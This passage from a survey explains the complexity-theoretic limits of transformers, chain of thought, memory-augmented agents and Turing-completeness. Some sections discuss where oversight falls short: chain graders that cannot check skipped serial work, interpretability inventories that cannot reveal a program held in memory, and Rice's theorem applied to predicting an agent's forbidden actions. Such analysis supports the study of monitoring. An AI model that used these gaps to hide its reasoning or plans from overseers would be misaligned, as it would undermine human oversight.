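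| AC0 | constant | AND, OR, NOT | adding two n-bit numbers | parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority | parity, sorting, multiplication, division | the word problem of A5, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| NC1 | proportional to log n | AND, OR, NOT with at most two inputs | the word problem of every finite group | |

The TC0 limit still allows multiplication, so the theorem doesn't rule out multiplying two forty-digit numbers in a single pass. Models that can't do this without writing out the steps fall short of the limit, perhaps because training doesn't find the right weights.

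### Five cups and sixty arrangements

The standard example of a task beyond a single pass is the word problem of a group called A5. Picture five cups in a row, A to E. Move P shifts the cups in places 1 and 2 one place to the right and moves the cup in place 3 to place 1. Move Q does the same in places 3, 4 and 5. The order of the moves matters, since P followed by Q turns ABCDE into CAEBD, while Q followed by P turns it into EABCD. Combinations of P and Q can produce exactly sixty rearrangements, which form A5. The word problem is to find the combined effect of a list of n of these rearrangements.

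The problem would be easy if order didn't matter. Suppose each instruction turned a pointer some number of places around a dial with sixty positions. The pointer's final position would depend only on the total, which a TC0 circuit can compute. A5 is the smallest group that cannot be built up from commutative groups, so no such shortcut is available.

A person would solve the cup problem by keeping a running product, updating the arrangement after each instruction. This takes n steps for n instructions. A faster method combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and needs only about log₂ n rounds, or seven for 128 instructions. That places the problem in NC1. In 1989 David Barrington proved that it is also as hard as any problem in NC1, so a constant-depth circuit for A5 would give one for every problem in that class. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed model can solve the word problem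 of A5 in one pass at every length.

The separation of TC0 from NC1 was still an assumption in 2026. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described it in January as widely believed but unproven, and He and colleagues still called it open in September. AI systems have since settled many famous questions in the field, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, covers forty groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none separates TC0 from NC1. Aaronson (2026) doesn't mention the separation either in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a 24 November post on new proofs that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit computes the permanent of a matrix.

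Anyone relying on the conjecture should check it again, because new results now arrive so quickly. Widespread belief is also weaker support than it used to be. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard hardness assumption. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, a forward pass would still lie in TC0, but A5 would no longer be an example of a task outside it.

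### Worst case and average case

A worst-case bound implies that every shallow circuit fails on some input, but a shallow circuit can still have near-perfect accuracy in practice. He and colleagues give an example with A5. Suppose that almost every list in use contains at most three instructions that move any cups. A shallow circuit can pick out those few and multiply them, so it is nearly always right, although the worst-case theorem still applies to A5.

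An average-case bound is much stronger, and for uniformly random lists A5 has one. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola supplied the main result in 2013, and the core of the argument is a disguise. Take any list g₁, …, gₙ, draw random elements h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ by

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

In the product of the new list, each hᵢ except h₀ and hₙ cancels with its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁⋯gₙ)hₙ. Anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original product from this. The new list is uniformly random, whatever the original was. So if a shallow circuit beats guessing on random lists by even a small margin, a larger shallow circuit can run it in parallel on many new lists made from the same original, compare how often each answer comes up, and find the right answer for any original list. The conjecture rules this out, so accuracy on random lists can exceed 1/60, the rate of guessing, only by an amount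 that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

The argument depends on the structure of A5. In S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five cups, a shallow circuit can count the odd rearrangements in the list to determine which half of the group contains the answer. Guessing within that half gives an accuracy of 1/60, twice the 1/120 from guessing among all the rearrangements.

### A theorem that is empty at real lengths

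Both kinds of bound hold only "for sufficiently large n", and the proofs seldom give the threshold. At any fixed input length, a big enough circuit can store every answer in a table. Where a theorem does give a threshold, a reader can check whether any real prompt is long enough for the bound to apply.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved such a theorem in 2024, and it needs no unproved conjecture. It concerns tasks in which a model must follow L lookups, each depending on the result of the one before. A model with L layers cannot do this in one pass if

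H ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the prompt length and H is the bandwidth of the pass: the number of attention heads per layer, times the size of each head, times the bits per number. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, turned the condition round to find the shortest prompt at which it guarantees failure:

n* = H^(2^(4L))

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 heads of size 128 and uses 16-bit numbers, so H = 57,344. It has 28 layers, which makes the exponent 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³. n* is therefore about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. For the 32-billion-parameter version, which has 64 layers, n* is about 10^(10^77.8). The formula gives 10⁷⁶ tokens even for a single layer with the smaller model's bandwidth. Kurtulush's test prompts had between a hundred and a few thousand tokens.

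The theorem is true, and it has no consequences for any prompt that anyone will ever write. Kurtulush says so, and treats it only as a reason to look for a similar pattern at ordinary lengths. The study compared three open models that either had to answer within a short limit, usually 32 tokens, or could first write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers, without and then with the reasoning:

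| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

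Written reasoning matters most where one step depends on another. Without it, accuracy also fell as the number of dependent steps in a problem rose, while with it accuracy stayed roughly level. But the theorem doesn't apply to these prompts, so the results can't confirm it. They also don't show which complexity classes the benchmarks belong to, though Kurtulush labels GSM8K "P-complete", meaning as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, which a constant-depth circuit can carry out. When a second AI model sorted individual questions into the theorem's categories, it agreed poorly with Kurtulush's labels (κ = 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

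### Letting the model read its own output

Each pass reads the tokens that earlier passes wrote, so a chain of T tokens consists of T passes in sequence. For the cup problem, a model can write down the arrangement after each instruction, so each pass needs only one lookup.

How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the input length n. A chain of c log n tokens adds very little. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c log n) possible chains of that length, which is only a fixed power of n. If the model always picks its most likely token, a constant-depth circuit can check every chain in parallel, testing whether the model would write each token given the ones before it, and keep the one chain that passes. The model is therefore still within TC0.

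*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that slightly modified transformers can recognize every regular language if the chain is longer, with a number of steps proportional to the input length n. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognize in one left-to-right reading. Tracking five cups is such a task, with sixty states. With polynomially many steps, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) summarize that a chain of thought takes log-precision transformers from TC0 to P.

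| Length of chain | What one model can solve at all input lengths |
|---|---|
| none, or a constant | problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | little or nothing more |
| proportional to n | also every regular language, including the word problem of A5 |
| polynomial in n | every problem in P |

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a chain of T steps can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. All these constructions assume that the context window can grow to hold the chain, but every real model's window has a limit.

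So the limit on what the model can solve also sets a minimum length for its chain of thought. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the chain for the cup problem must grow faster than any multiple of log n. A chain of n tokens is enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Alireza Amiri and colleagues proved tighter minimums for several problems without assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1. For example, their models must write a number of tokens proportional to n to compute the parity of n bits.

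The minimum chain length for parity applies to models with "hard" attention, in which each head reads a single position instead of averaging over many. A log-precision model with ordinary attention can count, and parity is in TC0, so the circuit bound doesn't require it to write any intermediate steps. Quoting the minimum length without the type of attention therefore leaves out a condition the result depends on.

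### Errors along the chain

The theorems about chains show that suitable weights exist, and they assume that the model gets every step right. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the model gets steps wrong. They treat a chain as a series of questions, each built from the earlier answers, and split the expected error into two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last question if all its earlier answers had been correct. The second is the extra error from reaching a different last question because an earlier answer was wrong.

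That extra error can be arbitrarily large even for a model whose individual answers are all close to the truth. If small differences have only limited effects at each step, it stays bounded, grows in proportion to the number of steps, or grows exponentially. A simple recursion illustrates the three cases. Let each step add an error ε and multiply the error it inherits by a. After K steps the total is

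ε(1 + a + a² + … + a^(K−1))

This levels off if a is below 1, equals Kε if a is 1, and explodes if a is above 1.

A chain of thought long enough for the theorem can still be too long for the model to complete reliably. In the cup problem, correct later moves never repair a wrong arrangement. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 128 steps without a mistake in only about 28% of attempts.

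### The ceiling of a task

Results on the power of chains show what some transformer could do with one. He and colleagues ask what a particular trained transformer can do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling(d, s) = the highest probability, over circuits C of depth at most d and size at most nˢ, that C(x) = y(x)

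Here x is a question drawn from the task's distribution and y(x) is its correct answer. The circuits may use random bits. The definition fixes d and s first. Otherwise, for any given n, a large enough circuit could store every answer, and the ceiling would always be 1. Running a model a constant number of times is also a shallow computation, so no such procedure can exceed the ceiling for its own depth and size.

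Three theorems follow, and they hold however the model was trained.

To test whether the chain is necessary, we can let the model write it, replace it with something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or the question repeated, and then make the model answer. The passes that wrote the chain then can't influence the answer. The answer comes from a simple replacement rule and a single pass, so accuracy is at most the ceiling, which is no better than guessing on random A5 lists.

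*Depth.* Suppose a shallow circuit tries to write the model's chains for it. Let η be the average distance between the two distributions of chains, where 0 means identical and 1 means that they never overlap. Swapping the circuit's chains for the model's own can lower accuracy by at most η, and the system with the swapped chains is subject to the ceiling. Therefore

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

If a model always solves long random A5 lists, η must be at least about 59/60. The tokens in its chain have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with n. The theorem doesn't determine how fast that number has to grow.

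*Locality.* The model produces its answer in one forward pass after the chain of thought ends. A shallow circuit given the question and the finished chain can therefore find the answer at least as often as the model does.

These theorems cover several designs that seem to escape the limit on a single pass. Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute with, but their content is fixed in advance, so they add width but not depth. Diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over a series of refinements, are still subject to the limit if the number of refinements doesn't grow with the input. The same is true of models that pass hidden vectors instead of words from step to step. A vector carries far more bits than a token, which might reduce the number of steps needed, but that number must still grow with the input to get past the limit. The proofs don't require the chain to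 be honest or readable. A separate measure, opaque serial depth, describes how much sequential work can happen without readable text.

Locality also limits automatic graders that read a chain in one pass. Such a grader can check a running product, because each entry follows from the previous one and the next instruction. If the chain skips the serial work between the question and a conclusion, the grader can check that conclusion only if a shallow circuit could do the skipped work.

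### Erasing the chain on group problems

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 elements from several groups. Models that learned to write the running product as a chain of thought solved A5 at every length with 1.000 accuracy. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing. They trained other models on lists of 32 elements using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Those models scored 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

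Models trained without a chain of thought could track the product only up to a limited number of elements. The limit was about 8 elements with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight, so each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled it. These figures are far more useful than the asymptotic theorem to someone with a list of 50 elements, but they are specific to these small models and this training method.

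Two of the results can't come from the theorems. In one experiment, the models wrote only every k-th running product, so each step had to combine k elements. All of them stayed at chance unless k was 1. Yet a four-layer model trained without a chain could combine about 30 elements in one pass, so depth doesn't rule out k = 2, and training evidently failed to find a solution that exists.

On the sixty-position dial, the ceiling is 1 because a shallow circuit can add up the turns, and models trained without a chain did solve the task at 128 elements. Models trained with a chain still fell to chance when the researchers erased it, as they did on A5, because they had learned to rely on a chain that the task doesn't require. A drop after erasure therefore shows that a particular model uses its chain, but only a separate proof about the ceiling can show that every model must use one.

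The researchers also gave the A5 problem, in words, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object's rotations and asked which of sixty orientations it ended in. With its full chain, the largest model scored 0.62 on lists of four rotations and 0.29 on lists of eight, below the 0.38 expected from a constant error rate per rotation. Beyond eight rotations, no model scored above 0.075, even with its chain. With the chain erased, or with none at all, no model exceeded 0.030 at any length, and scores were equally low on the two groups whose ceiling is 1. The small four-layer models combined thirty rotations, so depth can't be the obstacle to combining four.

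### Erasing the chain on mathematics benchmarks

He and colleagues then tested four models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American school competition. The models were Qwen3-32B and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. After each model wrote its reasoning, the researchers edited that reasoning and made the model answer immediately.

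Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the model. The remaining accuracy was 0.13 to 0.33, and was highest for the largest model. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.69 on AIME 2025 and by 0.82 on AIME 2024.

Other edits help to locate the answer within the chain. When Qwen3-32B could read only the first part of its reasoning on AIME 2024, its accuracy closely followed how often that part already stated the answer:

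| Share of chain kept | Accuracy | Share of problems with the answer already stated |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by no more than 0.045 on any model or benchmark, presumably because the sentence with the answer was still intact. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. The same pattern held across 19 Qwen3 checkpoints trained further with reinforcement learning, some with correct rewards and some with random ones.

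Nobody knows the highest accuracy a single forward pass can reach on MATH-500 or AIME. He et al. interpret the accuracy that remains after erasure as the part of the benchmark that the model can solve without serial computation. That is a reasonable description of these models under these edits, but it doesn't show that the lost 0.52 to 0.82 is beyond a single pass, because the dial experiment produced a total loss on a task that a single pass can solve. A model trained to answer directly might keep more. The experiments do show that most of these models' accuracy depends on their written reasoning, so a limit derived for a single pass would greatly underestimate what they can do with their chains.

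### What a chain cannot supply

A chain of thought lets a model do more computation with the information it has, but all its content comes from the question and the weights. Limits on stored information therefore still apply when a model can write out intermediate steps, while limits on the number of sequential steps take a different form.

Yu and colleagues proved a limit of this second sort. They showed that for some datasets of N questions, a transformer whose parameters each have a fixed number of digits needs about N parameters to answer every question correctly, ignoring smaller factors such as logarithms. This holds whether or not the model writes a chain of thought first.

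A counting argument shows why a chain doesn't help. A network with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. N yes-or-no questions have 2^N possible answer keys. If the network is to be able to match any key, it needs a different setting for each, so

bP ≥ N

A model needs at least 62,500 16-bit weights to store a million arbitrary yes-or-no answers. A chain of thought doesn't lower this minimum, because the weights and the question determine every token in the chain when the model always picks its most likely token. Choosing tokens at random would add bits, but those bits carry no information about the answer key.

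This result depends on the answers being arbitrary. When answers follow a rule, a chain can save a great deal of storage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 7 × 26, which a model can work out as 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. It needs to know only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition, rather than every product of a one-digit and a two-digit number. Yu and colleagues suggest that a chain probably has no effect on difficult problems without a known algorithm. But their theorem proves only that some datasets gain nothing, and a problem may have a pattern that nobody has yet described.

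They also proved that no fixed-precision transformer can memorize certain simple infinite datasets, with or without a chain of thought. This is consistent with the results that give P, which allow the precision of the model's numbers to grow with the input. For a finite list of unrelated facts, the counting bound applies to any fixed model, however long it reasons. To answer correctly about more facts than its weights can hold, the model must get the rest from outside.

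## Memory beyond the context window

A long enough chain of thought fills the context window. The context manager then has to choose what stays in it, and different choices give the same model very different computing power.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe such a system as a triple (T, D, C):

- T is a fixed model, which takes N tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
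- D is the decoding rule, which uses those probabilities to pick one token.
- C is the context manager, which keeps a stored text. At each step it copies up to N tokens of this text into the window, then updates the text with the token that T and D produced.

Only the stored text can grow with the input, so the system's ability to handle inputs longer than N depends on what C does with that text.

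The standard of comparison is the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step the machine reads one symbol on the tape, writes a symbol in its place, moves one position left or right, and updates its internal state. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. A kind of system is Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, one system of that kind can compute it on inputs of every length.

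If C could execute Python code, the whole system would be Turing-complete whatever the model did. Cui and colleagues therefore allow C only simple operations, such as copying, shifting and appending tokens.

### Summaries, queues and notebooks

Several coding assistants have a command that replaces older text with a summary. In Cui and colleagues' version, the system reads its input until the window is nearly full, has the model summarize the contents, discards the original and continues reading. Everything it retains about the earlier input is in the window. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of N tokens, the window has at most V^N possible contents. The system is therefore a finite-state machine that reads from left to right, so it can recognize only regular languages.

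Checking whether two texts are identical is beyond such a machine. Suppose the first text is n bits long, so that there are 2ⁿ possibilities. If 2ⁿ is greater than V^N, at least two different texts leave the window with the same contents, and the system must then treat them alike whatever comes next. Failure is certain for some texts once

n > N log₂ V

A context window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold at most about 17 million bits, or two megabytes. Ordinary files reach that size, so this bound matters in practice, unlike the lookup theorem, whose threshold is 10³⁴ digits. But the bound applies only if nothing except the summary survives, so it doesn't cover an assistant that can reopen the original file.

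A context manager can also treat the stored text as a queue. At each step, the model reads the first N tokens and outputs one token, which the software adds to the end of the text as it removes the first. The text therefore stays the same length as the input. A Turing machine with a tape proportional to the input length can simulate this system, so the system is no more powerful than such a machine.

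Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that the queue also reaches this limit. If the system copies each token as it arrives, the text rotates and every token eventually returns. One token can carry a mark for the Turing machine's position and state, and the system changes the text only near that mark. A window of two tokens is enough to move the mark in either direction.

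If the model may sometimes write two tokens in one step, the queue can grow, and the system is Turing-complete. Schuurmans and colleagues showed this with a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. They translated the machine into 2,027 rules and found a single prompt that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly. This arrangement is odd for a language model, which learns to predict the token right after the window, not one at the far end of the text.

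An earlier paper, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023), describes a system that can read and write memory at any named location. One location holds the next prompt. Software fetches the prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a short list of assignments, such as "write 1 here, move one place right, make B the next prompt", which the software carries out. The model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, serves as the processor, and its weights never change.

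The universal machine in this experiment had fifteen states and two symbols, and one state did the same thing for both symbols, so there were 29 prompts to check. The model answered all of them correctly. Because it always picked its most likely token, these checks cover everything it would have to do in the simulation. But the behaviour was brittle. Other models failed, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions. The software also did part of the computation, keeping track of the tape position and adding or subtracting 1.

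Cui and colleagues collect these results in a table, here in slightly different words:

| Context manager | Power of the system with one fixed model |
|---|---|
| Readable and writable memory | Turing machine |
| Queue, up to two tokens written per step | Turing machine |
| Queue, one token written per step | Turing machine with a tape proportional to the input |
| Summaries only | at most a machine with a fixed amount of memory |

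### Are transformers Turing-complete?

Jorge Pérez and colleagues wrote in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete. In lecture slides titled *Transformers and Turing Machines*, Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024) call that sentence "too informal" and say instead that a transformer decoder with a certain kind of attention, position embeddings and intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine. The short version is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a section titled "Transformers are Turing-complete", and Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, call the transformer a "fully capable, programmable computer".

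Cui and colleagues object that most of the proofs are about a family of models. Some proofs let the window grow to hold the input and every token written so far, some let the model store its numbers with more digits as the text gets longer, and many do both. Each input length then has its own transformer, just as it has its own circuit in circuit theory. A family of circuits can decide problems that no Turing machine can, because there need not be an algorithm that produces the circuits, but this does not make any single circuit a universal computer.

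A serious reply to the point about windows is that the transformer architecture has no built-in maximum window. The same weights can in principle process a text of any length, though perhaps badly, and anyone can run them at higher numerical precision. The neuroscientist Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023) at first argued that any transformer is a finite-state machine, but Akhlaghpour later withdrew the argument for this reason. The corrected post still rejects the published claims of Turing-completeness, but for reasons specific to each paper.

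How much the model has to grow also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) constructed transformers that simulate t steps of a Turing machine with a number of parameters proportional to (log t)³. The 16-bit number format that many models use is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. These transformers differ so little that they are close to a single model for every length anyone will need, provided the context window can hold the text.

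They also found that reasoning with summaries is efficient. To simulate a machine that uses s cells of tape, the model needs a window proportional to s, however long the computation runs. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' low rating of summaries, because the window sets the amount of memory, which stays fixed unless the window grows.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic search. The models that summarized as they went reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the whole chain failed beyond a certain length. Making these models larger helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

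The dispute is mostly about which quantities may grow. The results for a fixed model are the appropriate ones for judging a deployed model with a set context window, while the results for growing families help estimate how large a model a longer task would need.

### One transformer against an agent

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer has limits even with the unlimited window that Akhlaghpour's correction allows. Their first theorem covers transformers that do all their calculations with a fixed number of digits. Even with a chain of thought, no such transformer can give the right answer at every input length on a task where repeating part of the input always changes the answer. Arithmetic is one such task, since 1+1, 1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1 all have different values. With limited digits, the codes that mark each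 token's position eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which errors must begin.

Other theorems in the paper allow infinitely many digits. An attention head at position n divides a total weight of 1 among n positions. For a given model, the scores behind these weights stay between some −B and B, so no single weight exceeds e^(2B)/n. A change to one earlier token therefore has little direct effect on the last position of a long text. It also has indirect effects through the positions in between, which add a factor of ln n for each further layer. In a model with L layers, the output changes by at most

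C (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the model. This goes to zero as n grows, but in arithmetic a single digit can change the answer. The model therefore can't keep its preferred token ahead of the alternatives by any fixed margin at all lengths.

For a model with 28 layers, the bound doesn't restrict any real prompt unless C is extraordinarily small, because (ln n)²⁷/n is above 1 for every n from 3 to about 10⁵⁷. Qiao and colleagues also point out that the bound doesn't extend to models that compute with a fixed number of digits, which includes every real model.

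They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete when it needs no margin. Brösamle and Eckstein credit Hongjian Jiang and colleagues with proving Turing-completeness for a single fixed transformer, which needs exponentially many steps and precision that grows with the running time. Qiao and colleagues classify the same proof as one that applies only to inputs of bounded length.

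For agents, the result is positive. Qiao and colleagues' agent has a memory, a transformer that decides whether to continue, another that carries out one step, and a few simple tools. To simulate a Turing machine, it repeats this cycle:

1. The deciding transformer checks whether the computation has finished.
2. A search tool finds the machine's current position in memory and cuts out the few symbols around it.
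3. The executing transformer writes the new version of those symbols.
4. Another tool puts them back.

The executing transformer only handles a short piece of text, so its limited precision is not a problem. A computation of t steps takes at most t + 1 checks by the deciding transformer. One transformer can play both roles if a special symbol in the prompt indicates which is required. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, but they can search a memory of any length without error, which the transformers can't do.

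Qiao and colleagues also compared the two designs on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, a model had to answer in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the model picked the next operation, a second call computed it, and software wrote the result back into the expression. At 30 operators, accuracy was higher in the second condition by 23 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, it was no higher and sometimes lower, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

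Over the whole test, GLM-4.5-Air scored 72.9% alone and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while format or length failures rose from 11 to 90. An expression with 30 operators fits in any modern context window, so these results can't confirm a theorem about unbounded inputs. They are evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes when software stores the intermediate results and each call handles one small task. The agent also made about sixty calls for each of the longest expressions, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

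### The cost of finding things

Two systems can both be Turing-complete and still differ enormously in speed. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, treats the context window as a page and asks how many pages an agent must read to find one item among N. If the pages are in no known order, it reads (N + 1)/2 on average. With an index in which each entry leads to b others, it needs at most

⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

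Finding a page among a million would take about half a million reads without an index and four with one, if b is 100. If the agent adds a page of notes and looks something up at every step, the total number of reads over T steps grows as T² without an index, but only as T log T with one.

In an experiment by Mainen, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, looked up random codes stored ten to a page. With 500 codes, the model read a median of 21 pages and used 25,005 tokens without an index, compared with one page and 1,832 tokens with one. Scrambling the index lowered accuracy from 94% to 58%, which shows that the model was relying on it. Sorting the pages without an index didn't help GPT-4o-mini with 500 codes, but the much stronger GPT-5.4 needed only five reads when the pages were sorted.

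With 200 encyclopedia entries and a two-level index, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 27%, and in 73% of trials it used up its budget of 100,000 tokens, usually without opening a page. Mainen attributes this to the model recognizing the topics and generating answers from its training instead of looking them up. But familiarity can't be the whole cause, because the model scored 100% on the same entries with a one-level index. Mainen recommends that language models build indexes and that ordinary software search them.

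### A secret that the transcript cannot hold

In hangman, the host chooses a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose a chatbot is the host, the board shows _AKE, and the player guesses L. The correct answer is yes if the word is LAKE and no if it is CAKE. A chatbot that discards its private reasoning after each turn can use only the public conversation, which is the same in both cases.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this into an impossibility theorem. It concerns agents whose reply yₜ depends only on the public history H and the latest message x:

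yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Such an agent cannot guarantee both that the transcript leaves more than one secret possible and that every answer fits one secret fixed at the start. If two secrets are still possible and the next question has a different correct answer for each, the agent needs to answer differently depending on the secret. But its replies have the same distribution for both secrets, even if it chooses them at random.

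The definition excludes any agent with a private store that lasts from one turn to the next, which makes the theorem unusually easy to apply. Even a 16-bit store, enough to hold one word from a dictionary of 50,000, puts an agent outside the theorem.

The proof also requires that the secret can vary while the transcript stays the same. An agent whose weights always led it to choose "jazz" could work out the word again at each turn and answer consistently without any memory, because its weights would be the private store.

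Baldelli and colleagues tested agents by playing four turns and then copying the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that all fitted the game so far. An agent passed if it hadn't already revealed its word and confirmed that word alone. These are the percentages of 50 games that each agent passed:

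| What the agent keeps | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transcript only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Best of four retrieval memories | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| All its private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A private note, rewritten each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The retrieval memories store text outside the window, but they failed because they store only what has appeared in the conversation, and the secret word never does. The private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens. Private memory removes the theorem's obstacle, but the model still has to use the memory well. In a second task, where the agent played a patient with a hidden illness, the note brought GPT-OSS 120B to 96% but Qwen3 32B to only 18%.

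### An inventory of the interpreter

Many interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as a language or a place name. Suppose they could list every feature of one fixed model and each feature's effect on the next token. They would then know everything about T in the triple (T, D, C), but they still would not know what the memory contains.

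In Schuurmans' experiment with readable and writable memory, the model only had to apply 29 rules correctly. The same rules can run a program that sorts names or one that searches for passwords, because the program is stored in memory. A complete inventory of the model's features would be identical in both cases. It would describe an interpreter, software that carries out whatever program it receives. It wouldn't show what the program does, just as studying the Python interpreter alone doesn't show what a particular script does.

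The inventory is still useful, because someone who has both it and the current memory can explain each step as it happens. Most agents also keep their notes in ordinary language, so a model that reads an instruction to find passwords will probably activate features related to passwords. The difficulty is greatest when the program is in low-level code and each step looks like routine copying. A model could run such a program in principle, but the trouble Schuurmans had with simple conditionals suggests that models of that time were poor at it.

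The inventory can therefore support a claim such as "this model never produces that token after any window of N tokens". Showing that the whole system never carries out some plan also requires an account of what can get into the memory.

### Rice's theorem, and the reply that machines are finite

Even complete knowledge of the model and the memory doesn't always allow a prediction. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem about the properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

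The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "launch". For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P with its output suppressed and then prints "launch". The second program prints "launch" if and only if P stops, so the checker could decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. A similar construction works for the other properties.

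A Turing-complete agent can run any program from its memory, so no algorithm can predict for all possible memories whether the agent will ever take a given action. The theorem still allows a checker that answers "don't know" in some cases and is right in all the others. Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to verify. A filter can keep the word "launch" out of the output by deleting it, without predicting whether the agent will produce it.

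The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that real machines have finite memory and run for a finite time. A deterministic machine with M bits of memory has 2^M states. If it receives no further input, it must stop or repeat a state within that many steps, and after repeating a state it loops forever. Every question about its behaviour therefore has an answer that some algorithm can find. This is correct, but for one gigabyte of memory the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits.

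A limit on time helps more. If the starting memory is known and the run lasts at most a million steps, anyone can find out what the agent will do by running a copy of it. Checking every possible input is harder. Deciding whether some input of k bits leads to a forbidden action within a given number of steps is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case exists only if P = NP. Finite limits therefore make an impossible problem solvable, but solving it may take too much computation, and the amount depends on the particular system.

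People also disagree about whether a finite machine can count as Turing-complete. In the online discussion *yes, you can consider a finite computer in the real world*, one side asks whether the same program would still work if the machine had more memory. The other side replies that nobody will ever have unlimited memory, so the question is of no practical interest.

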